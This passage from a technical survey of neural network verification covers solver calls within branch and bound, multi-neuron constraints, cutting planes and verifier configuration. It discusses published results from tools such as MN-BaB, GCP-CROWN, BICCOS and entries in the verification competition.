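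Refinement as a whole had a much larger effect. On the same network, DeepZ certified 12% of images in 3.7 s each, while RefineZono certified 38% in 826 s. But DeepPoly, a better propagation method, gave much of the same improvement, certifying 30% in 0.9 s. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly and RefineZono both certified 46%, but DeepPoly took 0.6 s and RefineZono took 765 s. It therefore makes sense to check whether a tighter propagation method is enough before adding solver calls. Singh and colleagues suggest combining DeepPoly with refinement, because DeepPoly's relaxation of each ReLU also depends on the neuron's range.

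### LPs on subproblems during the search

nnenum, a verifier by Stanley Bak and colleagues, uses LPs within the search itself. It computes an over-approximation of the outputs that a subproblem can produce and checks whether this set contains an output that violates the property. It starts with zonotopes, whose ranges take only simple arithmetic. If these are too loose, it uses star sets, which describe the reachable values with linear constraints and need LPs to bound them. If the tighter set still overlaps the unsafe outputs, nnenum splits a ReLU and repeats the process on each part. A failed LP stage therefore costs time but leaves the search able to continue. In the 2026 competition, nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, as Ladner and colleagues report.

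Solving an LP on every subproblem is slow, as Gurobi's low speed in the fixed-bound experiment shows. Fast-and-Complete (Xu et al., 2021) solves fewer LPs by computing optimized linear bounds on a GPU for most of the search. It solves an LP when a subproblem has no unstable ReLUs left and the GPU bound is still negative.

The verifier may still need a solver at that point, even though f is linear on such a subproblem and linear propagation makes no relaxation error. Each split also restricts which inputs belong to the subproblem, so if the verifier minimizes the linear function over the whole input box, it may find the minimum at an input that the splits exclude.

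Take f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 on [−1, 1]. This equals |x| + 0.5, so its true minimum is 0.5. Plain CROWN uses the slope α = 1 and gives the bound −0.5, so the verifier splits the ReLU:

- With x ≥ 0, f = x + 0.5. Over the whole interval, the minimum is −0.5 at x = −1, which violates x ≥ 0.
- With x ≤ 0, f = −x + 0.5. Over the whole interval, the minimum is −0.5 at x = 1, which violates x ≤ 0.

Both bounds are negative and there is nothing left to split, so the verifier can never prove this property, even though it is true. With the slope 0.5, it could have proved the property before splitting, but the subproblems after the split have no slopes to adjust. In one dimension, the verifier could shorten the input interval, but with many inputs, a split usually cuts diagonally through the box, so the remaining region is no longer a box.

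An LP that includes the split constraints settles the matter. Three outcomes are possible:

- The minimum is positive, and the verifier drops the subproblem.
- The minimum is zero or negative, and the minimizer is a genuine counterexample because the LP represents the network exactly there.
- The constraints contradict each other, so the subproblem contains no inputs and the verifier drops it.

If the LP always finishes, every branch of the search ends in one of these outcomes, so the verifier is complete. If the LP times out, no splits remain and the verifier has to return "unknown".

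β-CROWN can do without the LP because its multipliers enforce the split constraints. The half with x ≥ 0 is the earlier example of a bound with one multiplier λ, where any λ between 0.5 and 1.5 proves the subproblem. When f comes closer to zero, the multipliers have to be more accurate. For f(x) = x + 0.01 with the same split, λ must lie within 0.01 of 1. No fixed number of iterations is therefore enough for every subproblem. A verifier that normally runs 50 iterations has to continue on a fully split subproblem until its sign is clear, or solve the LP.

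Converged multipliers also do not directly produce a counterexample. If the minimum is negative, the bound stays negative however long the verifier optimizes the multipliers, and it still has to find an input that attains a negative value. The LP solver returns such an input along with the minimum.

On large networks, the search may rarely reach these LPs. The adversarially trained network in MIPVerify's tests had 546 unstable ReLUs per image on average. Each split may fix the signs of other neurons too, but a branch could still need hundreds of splits before no unstable ReLUs remain. Solving LPs only at that point makes the verifier complete, but it does little for a search that times out much higher in the tree.

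### Solving the whole instance as a MILP

A verifier can also give the whole problem to a MILP solver. In its complete mode, RefineZono first runs DeepZ on the whole network. If DeepZ fails to prove the property, RefineZono uses the ranges DeepZ computed to build the MILP.

Singh and colleagues compared MILPs built from interval, LP and DeepZ ranges on a small MNIST network. All three versions certified 85% of the images, in an average of 123 s with interval ranges, 35 s with LP ranges and 28 s with DeepZ ranges. Interval ranges are the fastest to compute but produce a much harder MILP. LP ranges are tight but take longer to compute, and DeepZ ranges are a compromise between the two. The averages also depend on how often each version needed the MILP, because the verifier skipped it when the range analysis had already proved the property.

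α,β-CROWN uses the same approach on smaller networks. According to its team's description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, it computes tight neuron ranges with α-CROWN and then solves a MILP built from them. The description gives neither a size threshold nor a separate time limit for the MILP. The competition limits the time for each instance, and a timeout scores zero. Time spent on an unfinished MILP can't be used for branch and bound, although the solver's best lower bound is still valid and proves the property if it is positive.

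The number of unstable ReLUs, which equals the number of binary variables, seems a more natural measure of difficulty than network size. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) timed a MILP solver on a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Solve times rose almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, and many runs reached the 2,500 s limit. However, these runs computed the exact minimum of f, and proving that the minimum is positive can take much less time.

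Even the number of unstable ReLUs doesn't reliably predict solve time across different networks. Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 residual network in 15 s per image, although it had about 1,906 unstable ReLUs. An MNIST network with only 298 took 312 s, and verification timed out on 16% of images. Before the final MILP, the verifier ruled out an average of 6.9 labels per image on the residual network and none on the MNIST network. On at least half of the residual network's images, the solver didn't need to branch. A rule for calling the MILP solver would probably work better if it also used the number of remaining labels and how far their lower bounds are from zero.

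### A nonlinear solver for upper bounds in E-Globe

All of these calls try to prove the property or narrow the ranges. E-Globe also calls a solver to look for counterexamples. It uses β-CROWN for lower bounds and a nonlinear solver for upper bounds on the minimum of f. In the nonlinear program, each unstable ReLU has two non-negative variables, p and q, with

z = p − q, y = p, p·q = 0.

The last condition forces at least one of p and q to be zero. If q = 0, the output equals the input, and if p = 0, the output is zero. Any point that satisfies these constraints corresponds to a real input and the network's true output. The solver finds local minima, so the value it returns may be above the true minimum. A negative value still gives a counterexample.

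E-Globe calls the solver at two points:

- At the root, it runs the solver if α-CROWN has not proved the property.
- During branch and bound, it counts the child subproblems that β-CROWN has bounded. When the count exceeds a set limit, it runs the solver on the current child and resets the count.

Li, Kazi and colleagues recommend choosing the limit so that β-CROWN runs for about as long between two solver calls as one call takes. If a call takes as long as 20 child bounds, E-Globe makes one call for roughly every 20 children and splits its bounding time about equally between β-CROWN and the solver. The schedule depends only on the count, so the solver may run on a child that β-CROWN has just proved. But the child's parent is always the open subproblem with the lowest bound, which is a sensible place to look for a counterexample.

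The algorithm sets no time limit for a single solver call. To shorten the calls, E-Globe starts each one from an earlier solution, which made the solver 2 to 5 times faster in one test case. If a call doesn't improve the upper bound, E-Globe keeps the old one and continues. The search stops when either bound settles whether the property holds, when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches an iteration limit. It can therefore end with the sign of the minimum unknown, and Li, Kazi and colleagues classify the method as incomplete.

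The printed algorithm also appears to contain a misprint. It updates the global lower bound with the maximum of the children's bounds, but a valid global bound is the minimum over all open subproblems, as in the algorithm by Bunel and colleagues. After the first split in the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, the children have bounds of 0.5 and −0.5. Taking the maximum would declare the property proved while the child with bound −0.5 is still open.

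Li, Kazi and colleagues compared E-Globe's upper bounds with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, on 100 CIFAR-10 cases. At a radius of 0.03, E-Globe's nonlinear solver found the optimal value in every case, while PGD found it in 42%. But they treated PGD as giving no valid upper bound when it found no counterexample, although the value of f at any allowed input is an upper bound. The comparison also doesn't show how many counterexamples PGD missed, which matters more for verification than the exact minimum.

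Tjeng and colleagues used MIPVerify to measure how often PGD misses counterexamples. On the MNIST network from their ablation, PGD found counterexamples for 4.11% of images at a radius of 0.1, and the exact figure was 4.38%. On a network with the same architecture, trained and tested at a radius of 0.4, the figures were 39.2% and 49.0%. A stronger search would therefore add little at the smaller radius, but at the larger one PGD missed about a fifth of the images that had counterexamples.

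For properties that are true, the nonlinear solver can help only indirectly. E-Globe favours splits that match the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in the solver's best solution. On one hard instance, this raised the lower bound faster than FSB alone, most clearly after about 200 rounds of branching. A single instance can't show whether the improvement usually makes up for the time spent on solver calls.

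## Adding multi-neuron constraints and cutting planes

A verifier can get tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation gives, without calling an LP solver, by adding further constraints to linear bound propagation. It gives each constraint a multiplier and improves the multipliers by gradient steps on a GPU. Extra constraints make each bound slower to compute, so the verifier still has to choose where to use them.

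### How MN-BaB bounds a subproblem

For each subproblem, Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, MN-BaB, first computes a DeepPoly bound, then refines that bound by adjusting the slopes α, a multiplier β for each split, and a multiplier γ for each multi-neuron constraint.

The constraints come from PRIMA. For a layer of ReLUs with inputs z and outputs y, they have the form

P·y + Q·z − p ≤ 0,

with one row per constraint. When the backward pass reaches this layer, the bound is a linear function a·y + b of the outputs. MN-BaB adds the term

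γ·(P·y + Q·z − p), with γ ≥ 0.

As with the multipliers for splits, any γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. The coefficients of y become a + γ·P, and MN-BaB continues the backward pass with these coefficients.

In the two-neuron example, f = c − y1 − y2 and the joint constraint is y1 + y2 − (z1 + z2)/2 − 1 ≤ 0. Adding γ times the left-hand side to f gives

c − γ − (1 − γ)(y1 + y2) − γ(z1 + z2)/2.

For γ between 0 and 1, the backward pass uses the upper lines y ≤ z/2 + 1, and the bound becomes c − 3 + γ. At γ = 0 this is the bound from linear propagation, and at γ = 1 it is the true minimum, c − 2. With c = 2.5, any γ above 0.5 and up to 1 proves the property without a split.

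Ferrari and colleagues do not say whether MN-BaB stops work on a subproblem once its DeepPoly bound is positive. Skipping the second step would then be sound and would avoid most of the computation on easy subproblems. If MN-BaB always runs both steps, the DeepPoly bound serves only as a starting point.

MN-BaB computes the ranges of hidden neurons with the same procedure. Separate slopes and multipliers for every neuron's range would take too much memory, so all neurons in a layer share one set for their lower bounds and another for their upper bounds. Memory still limits how many subproblems MN-BaB can process together. On ResNet6-A, a CIFAR-10 network with 10,340 ReLUs, the batch size was 4 after a split in the first ReLU layer and 100 after a split in the last.

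### Cost-adjusted branching

The batch sizes differ because a split leaves the ranges of its own layer and all earlier layers unchanged. MN-BaB recomputes only the ranges of later layers, so splits near the output need much less computation. Cost-adjusted branching therefore divides each split's expected gain by the computation it is expected to need and chooses the split with the highest ratio.

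The cost is an estimate of the floating-point operations needed for the new bounds. For a split in layer k of an L-layer network, it is

Σ (i = k + 1 to L) 2·dᵢ·Cᵢ,

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Cᵢ is the cost of one back-substitution from that layer to the input. The factor 2 covers the lower and upper bounds. A fully connected layer adds its number of weights to Cᵢ, and a ReLU layer adds its number of neurons plus its number of multi-neuron constraints.

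In a network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output, a split takes about 10 million operations in the first hidden layer, 6 million in the second and 60,000 in the third, ignoring the ReLU layers. Branching by expected gain per operation therefore chooses a first-layer split over a third-layer split only if its expected gain is more than 167 times as large.

That can be the wrong choice far from a proof. Suppose the gap to zero is 1, a first-layer split gains 0.2 and a third-layer split gains 0.05. By the formula for complete trees, using only first-layer splits takes 63 nodes, which require about as much computation as 10,500 third-layer splits. Using only third-layer splits takes about 2 million nodes. Third-layer splits are better only when the gap is below about 0.5. Like BaDNB's rule for raising the iteration budget, the ratio compares single steps and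 doesn't account for how savings compound down the tree.

Ferrari and colleagues nevertheless found the computation required for the next step to be a good approximation in practice. They tested it with Active Constraint Score (ACS) branching, which prioritizes neurons whose multi-neuron constraints strongly influence the bound. A neuron's score is the sum of the absolute values of its entries in γ·P and γ·Q, so calculating it requires no further backward pass. Adjusting these scores for the required computation made verification faster on every property, by about 50% on average.

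### The ablation on ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B

The ablation covers the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with perturbations of 1/255. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture, but ResNet6-B had stronger adversarial training, which makes it easier to verify. At most 75% of the images can be verified on ResNet6-A and 71% on ResNet6-B, because the network misclassified the others or an attack succeeded on them. Each cell gives verified accuracy and mean time.

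| Branching | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 30%; 0.4 s | 58%; 0.7 s |
| None | yes | 39%; 13.2 s | 61%; 4.1 s |
| BaBSR | no | 42%; 247.1 s | 61%; 78.3 s |
| BaBSR | yes | 47%; 212.8 s | 63%; 65.5 s |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | no | 46%; 219.3 s | 63%; 64.9 s |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | yes | 48%; 202.7 s | 65%; 51.1 s |
| FSB | yes | 45%; 239.7 s | 64%; 67.0 s |
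| ACS | yes | 51%; 186.4 s | 65%; 52.0 s |
| ACS, cost-adjusted | yes | 55%; 170.7 s | 67%; 37.8 s |

With the constraints, BaBSR verified five more images on ResNet6-A, and its mean time fell by 34 s. The limit was 600 s per image, so five fewer timeouts can account for up to 30 s of this reduction. On ResNet6-B, the mean fell by 13 s, and two fewer timeouts can account for up to 12 s of that. The lower means therefore come mostly from solving a few more images, and they are little evidence about speed on images that both versions solved.

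Adjusting BaBSR for the computation each split requires verified 46% of images on ResNet6-A and 63% on ResNet6-B. Adding multi-neuron constraints to plain BaBSR instead verified 47% and 63%, in almost the same time. When the constraints were added to the adjusted BaBSR, they verified only two more images on each network. A verifier whose bounds are slow to compute may therefore gain as much from splits that need less computation as from tighter bounds.

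The constraints are more useful when they also guide the branching. Replacing BaBSR with ACS, which requires the multipliers γ, verified four more images on ResNet6-A and two more on ResNet6-B. These differences are small for a sample of 100 images, but both favor ACS.

### Why slower bounds can save time in a search

On ResNet6-A, adding the constraints at the root verified nine more images but increased the mean time by a factor of 33. This extra time may still be worthwhile, because images that the faster bound leaves undecided go on to branch and bound, where each can take up to 600 s.

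Computing one bound with the constraints, without branching, is much faster than that search. On ResNet6-B, it verified 61% of images in 4.1 s on average. The BaBSR search without constraints also verified 61%, but took 78.3 s. On ResNet6-A, the constraints alone verified 39% in 13.2 s, while the search verified three more images but took 247.1 s.

By the break-even rule for switching methods, a bound that takes 33 times as long to compute has to save about five levels of splitting. Ferrari and colleagues counted the subproblems needed to reach the same lower bound with and without the constraints. The constraints reduced the number by two to three orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 7 to 10 levels and more than makes up for the slower bounds. Timeouts affect this comparison less than a comparison of raw subproblem counts, because both searches have to reach the same bound.

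The factor of 33 is only a rough estimate of the ratio of running times inside the tree, because it includes the time to build the constraints. Constraints built for the whole input region remain valid in every subproblem, so a verifier can build them once and reuse them, which may lower the ratio per subproblem.

The constraints had little effect on easy properties, where the tree is too small for the saving to matter. On the hardest ones, the search with BaBSR and no constraints took up to 33 times as long as MN-BaB with constraints and ACS. (That this equals the ratio at the root is a coincidence.)

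### Cutting planes from a MILP solver

PRIMA's constraints relate ReLUs within a single layer. A MILP solver can find constraints, called cutting planes or cuts, that link several layers. A cut is a linear inequality that every MILP solution satisfies but some solutions with fractional δ violate. Adding it tightens the relaxation without removing any input the network could receive.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that a MILP solver could sometimes solve problems on which faster verifiers timed out. With tight neuron ranges from α-CROWN, the solver needed far fewer branches, because the cuts it found before branching were very effective. However, it was slow to bound each node on a CPU. Their method, GCP-CROWN, therefore takes only the cuts from the solver and bounds and branches on a GPU.

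A cut in GCP-CROWN can involve the inputs z, outputs y and binary variables δ of any unstable ReLUs:

Σ (hⱼ·zⱼ + gⱼ·yⱼ + qⱼ·δⱼ) ≤ d.

As in MN-BaB, each cut enters the bound with a non-negative multiplier. The variables δ need a new propagation rule because ordinary linear propagation eliminates them when it forms the upper line of the triangle. Zhang and colleagues derived one that keeps them and still handles one layer at a time. Without cuts, this rule reduces to β-CROWN.

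The search works as follows:

1. Start branch and bound on the GPU with β-CROWN bounds. At the same time, start one MILP process on the CPU for each label to be ruled out, with branching switched off.
2. At every round of branch and bound, collect any new cuts from the MILP processes.
3. Use them in the bounds of all subproblems processed from then on.

The solver works only on the root problem. Every subproblem covers part of the root's input region, so the cuts are valid throughout the tree.

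When more subproblems are open than fit in a batch, GCP-CROWN takes those with the highest lower bounds first, whereas most verifiers start with the lowest. Subproblems close to a proof often need no cuts, so the verifier can settle them while the solver is still generating cuts. It leaves the hardest ones until stronger cuts are available. For the same reason, it starts with the label that is easiest to rule out.

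This order tightens the bounds as the search proceeds, without estimating how long tighter bounds would take to compute or how much they would help. The verifier handles easy subproblems first, when there are few cuts, so their bounds are fast to compute. If the solver finds no cuts, the search continues with β-CROWN bounds. But a false property may take longer to disprove, because the verifier leaves the subproblems with the lowest bounds until last, and these seem most likely to contain a counterexample.

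### What the cuts add

Zhang and colleagues used the same OVAL properties and one-hour limit as De Palma and colleagues. The cells give timeouts, mean time and mean number of branches.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 3%; 118 s; 208,018 | 2%; 78 s; 116,913 | 0%; 5.7 s; 41 |
| MILP solver with α-CROWN ranges | 3%; 336 s; 8,523 | 0%; 204 s; 2,030 | 0%; 77 s; 1,364 |
| GCP-CROWN | 0%; 4.1 s; 2,581 | 0%; 3.0 s; 2,095 | 0%; 3.9 s; 111 |

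Since GCP-CROWN without cuts is β-CROWN, comparing the first and last rows is close to an ablation of the cuts. The cuts removed all five timeouts, which had accounted for 108 s of β-CROWN's 118 s average on Base and 72 s of its 78 s average on Wide. β-CROWN averaged about 10.5 s on Base and 6.4 s on Wide for the properties it solved. GCP-CROWN's averages are lower than these, even though they include the five hard properties.

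The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the search order changed too. On Deep, GCP-CROWN needed more branches than β-CROWN, although extra constraints should normally make the search tree smaller. Other differences between the runs probably contributed to that result.

On Wide, GCP-CROWN and the MILP solver needed almost the same number of branches, but the MILP solver took 68 times as long. This fits the view that the solver's cuts are strong and its node bounds are the bottleneck. However, the MILP baseline ran on Gurobi, while GCP-CROWN took its cuts from CPLEX because Gurobi cannot export them.

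A second test used seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, most adversarially trained, with 200 images per network. GCP-CROWN's verified accuracy was higher than β-CROWN's on all seven, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Its mean time was also higher on five, including one where it took 58 s instead of 32 s. The β-CROWN results came from an earlier paper, so the times are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that cuts can slow down a search with few hard subproblems, even though finding the cuts takes no GPU time.

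### Cuts inferred from proved subproblems

On large networks, the MILP solver may not produce any cuts before the verifier runs out of time. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, a method that avoids the solver by deriving cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, which gives the cut

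δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

In general, if a proved subproblem has k ReLUs fixed as active and some others fixed as inactive, the cut is

Σ (active) δⱼ − Σ (inactive) δⱼ ≤ k − 1.

This cut, unlike the solver's cuts, removes inputs that the network could receive, but only those for which the verifier has already proved the property. So a positive bound on another subproblem still rules out counterexamples in that subproblem.

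In this basic form, the cut adds no information to the rest of the same tree. Every other open subproblem differs from the proved one at some split, so it fixes at least one of the cut's ReLUs the opposite way, which already satisfies the cut. For example, a subproblem with ReLU 1 active has δ1 = 1, which is enough to satisfy it.

Zhou and colleagues make the cuts useful in two ways, first by shortening them. If fixing ReLU 3 as inactive is enough alone for a proof, the cut becomes δ3 ≥ 1, which tightens every subproblem that has not yet split ReLU 3. BICCOS scores each ReLU's influence on the proof to decide which ReLUs to drop. The shorter combination of fixed ReLUs covers a larger region, so it needs its own proof.

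The second is to grow several shallow trees before the main search, each with different splits, so that a cut from one tree can help in another. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, a tree that first splits z1 proves the half with z1 ≤ 0 and gives the cut δ1 = 1. By symmetry, a tree that first splits z2 gives the cut δ2 = 1. With both cuts, the relaxation at the root has y1 = z1 and y2 = z2, and its bound of 0.5 proves the property without combining the two splits in one tree.

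BICCOS creates cuts before the main search and whenever the search proves a subproblem, and it applies them to all open subproblems. Splits fix some of the variables δ in these cuts. Zhou and colleagues extended GCP-CROWN's propagation rule to handle these fixed variables, so the verifier does not have to rewrite the cuts for each subproblem.

They report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts and verifies more instances than earlier methods, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that are too large for MILP cuts. The effect was much smaller in a later test. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran BICCOS and β-CROWN on 14 networks with a 150 s time limit. BICCOS verified more images on eight networks, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the same number on the other six. These tests limited the Euclidean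 length of the whole perturbation instead of the change in each pixel. Both verifiers had very loose bounds in this setting, which leaves BICCOS few proved subproblems to learn cuts from.

### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

Recent work also tries to limit the computation that tight relaxations require by restricting where the verifier uses them. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) build joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that also splits cases. Marabou uses the method only before the first split and computes all later bounds with DeepPoly.

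The selection rule adapts a heuristic for branching, on the grounds that a neuron worth splitting probably has a loose relaxation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run DeepPoly and stop if it proves the property.
2. Score each unstable neuron by the width of the range that remains for the network's output when the neuron's cases are considered separately.
3. Choose the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
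4. Build joint constraints for these neurons and tighten their constants by gradient steps. Repeat this for every combination of active and inactive states, and keep the weakest constant so that the constraint holds in all of them.
5. Use an LP solver to tighten the neuron ranges with the new constraints.
6. Repeat until the ranges stop improving, up to ten times in the experiments.

The small group size matters because d neurons have 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 possible sign patterns for the constraints, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

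Shmuel and Katz compared the method with plain DeepPoly and with a version that builds constraints for nearly all neurons. They used fully connected MNIST networks with at most 800 hidden neurons and limited each query to 14,100 s. Each cell gives the number of solved queries and their mean time.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97; 129 s | 100; 67 s | 40; 5,003 s |
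| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33; 501 s | 98; 294 s | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26; 16 s | 29; 1,321 s | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18; 6,742 s | 18; 6,138 s | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10; 46 s | 29; 54 s | 36; 6,485 s |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18; 19 s | 27; 22 s | 18; 50 s |

In total, the selective version solved 301 of 344 queries, compared with 202 for DeepPoly and 94 for the version with nearly all neurons. About two thirds of its lead over DeepPoly comes from the eight-layer network. The mean times are hard to compare because they cover only solved queries, so a method that solves more hard queries can have a higher mean.

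Building constraints for nearly all neurons was usually far too slow, but it solved every query on the bilinear network, seven more than the selective version. The best number of neurons therefore depends on the network and the time limit. On most networks, the selective version was slower than DeepPoly on several dozen easy queries, because it builds constraints whenever the first DeepPoly bound fails, even if a few splits would have finished the proof.

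These results do not show how much the joint constraints contribute by themselves, because the selective version also uses an LP solver to tighten ranges and the DeepPoly version does not. Running the LP step without joint constraints would separate the two effects, and choosing neurons at random would show whether the selection rule matters.

### Fixing the costliest multipliers at the root

Chiu and colleagues' method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, restricts a different part of the computation. It computes tight bounds for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The allowed inputs form a ball, which the first layer's weights turn into a tilted ellipsoid of possible ReLU inputs. Interval ranges enclose the ellipsoid in a box, which can be much larger. Even for a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

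The new method keeps the exact image of the ball as an additional constraint. The diamond in the two-neuron example is the same kind of set, since it is the exact image of a square of inputs. The resulting bound contains a term that must be at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M, built from the layer's weights and the constraint's multipliers. Computing with this condition directly would be too slow on a large network. Chiu and colleagues replace the eigenvalue with the largest of the sums

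Mᵢᵢ + Σ (j ≠ i) (lⱼ/lᵢ)·|Mᵢⱼ|,

or with zero if all of them are negative. This number is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so the bound remains valid for any positive weights l.

This term still takes more computation than any other part of the bound, because M changes whenever the multipliers do. At the root, the verifier optimizes the multipliers and the weights l together with everything else. During branch and bound, it fixes these multipliers and weights at their final root values, so it has to compute the term only once. The bound stays valid. The verifier continues to adjust the remaining values, including the multipliers for the splits, and starts each subproblem from its parent's values.

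The table shows the five networks trained without a limit on how much their outputs can change when the input changes. The verifier applies the new constraint only to the first layer of these networks. The cells list verified accuracy and mean time, and the two searches had a time limit of 150 s.

| Network | β-CROWN search | Affine-image bound, no search | Affine-image search |
|---|---|---|---|
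| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 29.5%; 109 s | 69%; 10 s | 86.5%; 27 s |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 2.5%; 147 s | 90.5%; 4 s | 96.5%; 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 24%; 105 s | 51.5%; 21 s | 61.5%; 40 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 12.5%; 122 s | 39.5%; 25 s | 49%; 49 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 12.5%; 118 s | 37.5%; 21 s | 42%; 43 s |

On every network, the affine-image bound without splitting verified at least twice as many images as the β-CROWN search, in at most about a fifth of the time. Adding branch and bound raised the share of images verified by 4.5 to 17.5 percentage points and increased the mean time by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, so the search remained practical with the slow-to-compute term held fixed.

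Chiu and colleagues describe the fixed multipliers as a design choice and do not compare them with multipliers that change during the search. The best values probably change as splits accumulate, so deeper in the tree the fixed multipliers should give looser bounds than updated ones would. A verifier could update them again on subproblems where splitting has stopped making progress, by the same logic as BaDNB's larger iteration budgets.

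## Settings for whole instances, and comparisons between verifiers

An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. Before the search starts on each instance, the verifier also fixes which methods to run, in what order and for how long. A common order is an attack, a one-pass bound, an optimized bound such as α-CROWN, and then branch and bound if all of these fail.

Suppose an early stage takes t seconds and settles a share p of the instances that reach it. If the later stages would have needed T seconds on average for the instances it settles, adding the stage saves time when t < p·T. In Ferrari and colleagues' ablation on ResNet6-A, the one-pass bound took 0.4 s and verified 30% of images, so it saves time if the later stages would need more than about 1.3 s on average for those images. T may be small, because instances that a quick bound can settle are often easy for the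 later stages too. But a stage that fails to settle an instance can still help, since the search can start from its slopes and neuron ranges.

### How much the early stages settle

SuperSimple, a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, runs only the early stages: a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. It returns "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. Ladner and colleagues give results for each benchmark, which is a set of related instances. The table compares how many properties SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN proved.

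| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift (MNIST) | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 161 | 418 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |
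| All 24 benchmarks in the regular track | 544 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack was therefore enough to refute most of the false properties, but proving most of the true ones took more than bounds on the whole region.

The choice of instances partly explains the zeros. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, left out every property that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU, so α-CROWN may have run out of time on these large networks.

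### Settings for each benchmark

A verifier hardly needs branch and bound on MalBeWare but needs it for nearly every proof on CIFAR-100. Many teams therefore change their settings between benchmarks, which the competition allows.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. It then computes a loose enclosure of the network's outputs, a tighter one if that fails, and finally the exact set of outputs where possible. For each benchmark, the NNV team chooses the starting method based on the size of the network and its input, and may start with the exact method. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input region on small networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones.

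Of the two published α,β-CROWN configurations described earlier, the one for ACAS Xu runs α-CROWN and β-CROWN for ten iterations each, while the one for the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf runs them for 200 and 50. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, so each split probably simplifies the problem a lot and short runs are enough. The power-grid networks have 22 to 402 inputs and contain sigmoids, sines and cosines as well as ReLUs. A tight bound at the root probably helps more there, and the 200 iterations before branching add little to the total computation if the search then goes through thousands of subproblems.

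α,β-CROWN can also replace the search with a MILP on smaller networks. All of these choices apply to a whole benchmark, so an easy property gets the same settings as a hard one. They also require someone who knows the verifier well. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, avoids this by using the same settings on every benchmark. It solved 2,637 instances in 2026, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, but the two differ in too many other ways for this to measure the value of tuning.

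### Learned settings and timeout prediction

Automated algorithm configuration replaces hand tuning with a program that runs the verifier on sample instances under many combinations of settings and keeps those that work best. Because different instances may need different settings, the program can also keep a portfolio of complementary combinations.

König, van Rijn and Hoos built a portfolio of MILP solver settings for neural network verification and tested it with two verifiers. CPU time fell by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. CPU time matters here because running several settings in parallel can shorten the wait without reducing computation. Solver settings can therefore make a large difference, but we can't tell from these results how much of the saving came from tighter bounds and how much from better branching, because a MILP solver does both. König's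 thesis also has a chapter on configuring MILP-based verifiers.

Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically. That problem is harder in one respect. The best number of iterations depends on the branching rule, the batch size and the method for computing neuron ranges, so a configurator has to tune all four together.

A learned model could also choose settings for each property, as De Palma and colleagues suggested. To train it, one could run a method with quick, loose bounds and a method with tight bounds on many properties and record which finishes first. The model's inputs could include the number of unstable ReLUs, the bound at the root and how much the first few splits improve that bound. The training data would be incomplete, because when both methods time out, we can't tell which would have finished first. This happens mostly on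 the hard properties for which the choice matters most.

Predicting timeouts is a related problem, which Kaulen, König and Hoos addressed in a 2025 paper on ending branch-and-bound runs early. In Kaulen's tests of α,β-CROWN on six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out at the 1,000 s limit. These runs took about 35 days in total. A predictor that identified each of them after 100 s would save about 31 of those days. But it would also stop some runs that would have succeeded, so a test of the predictor has to count the lost proofs as well as the time saved.

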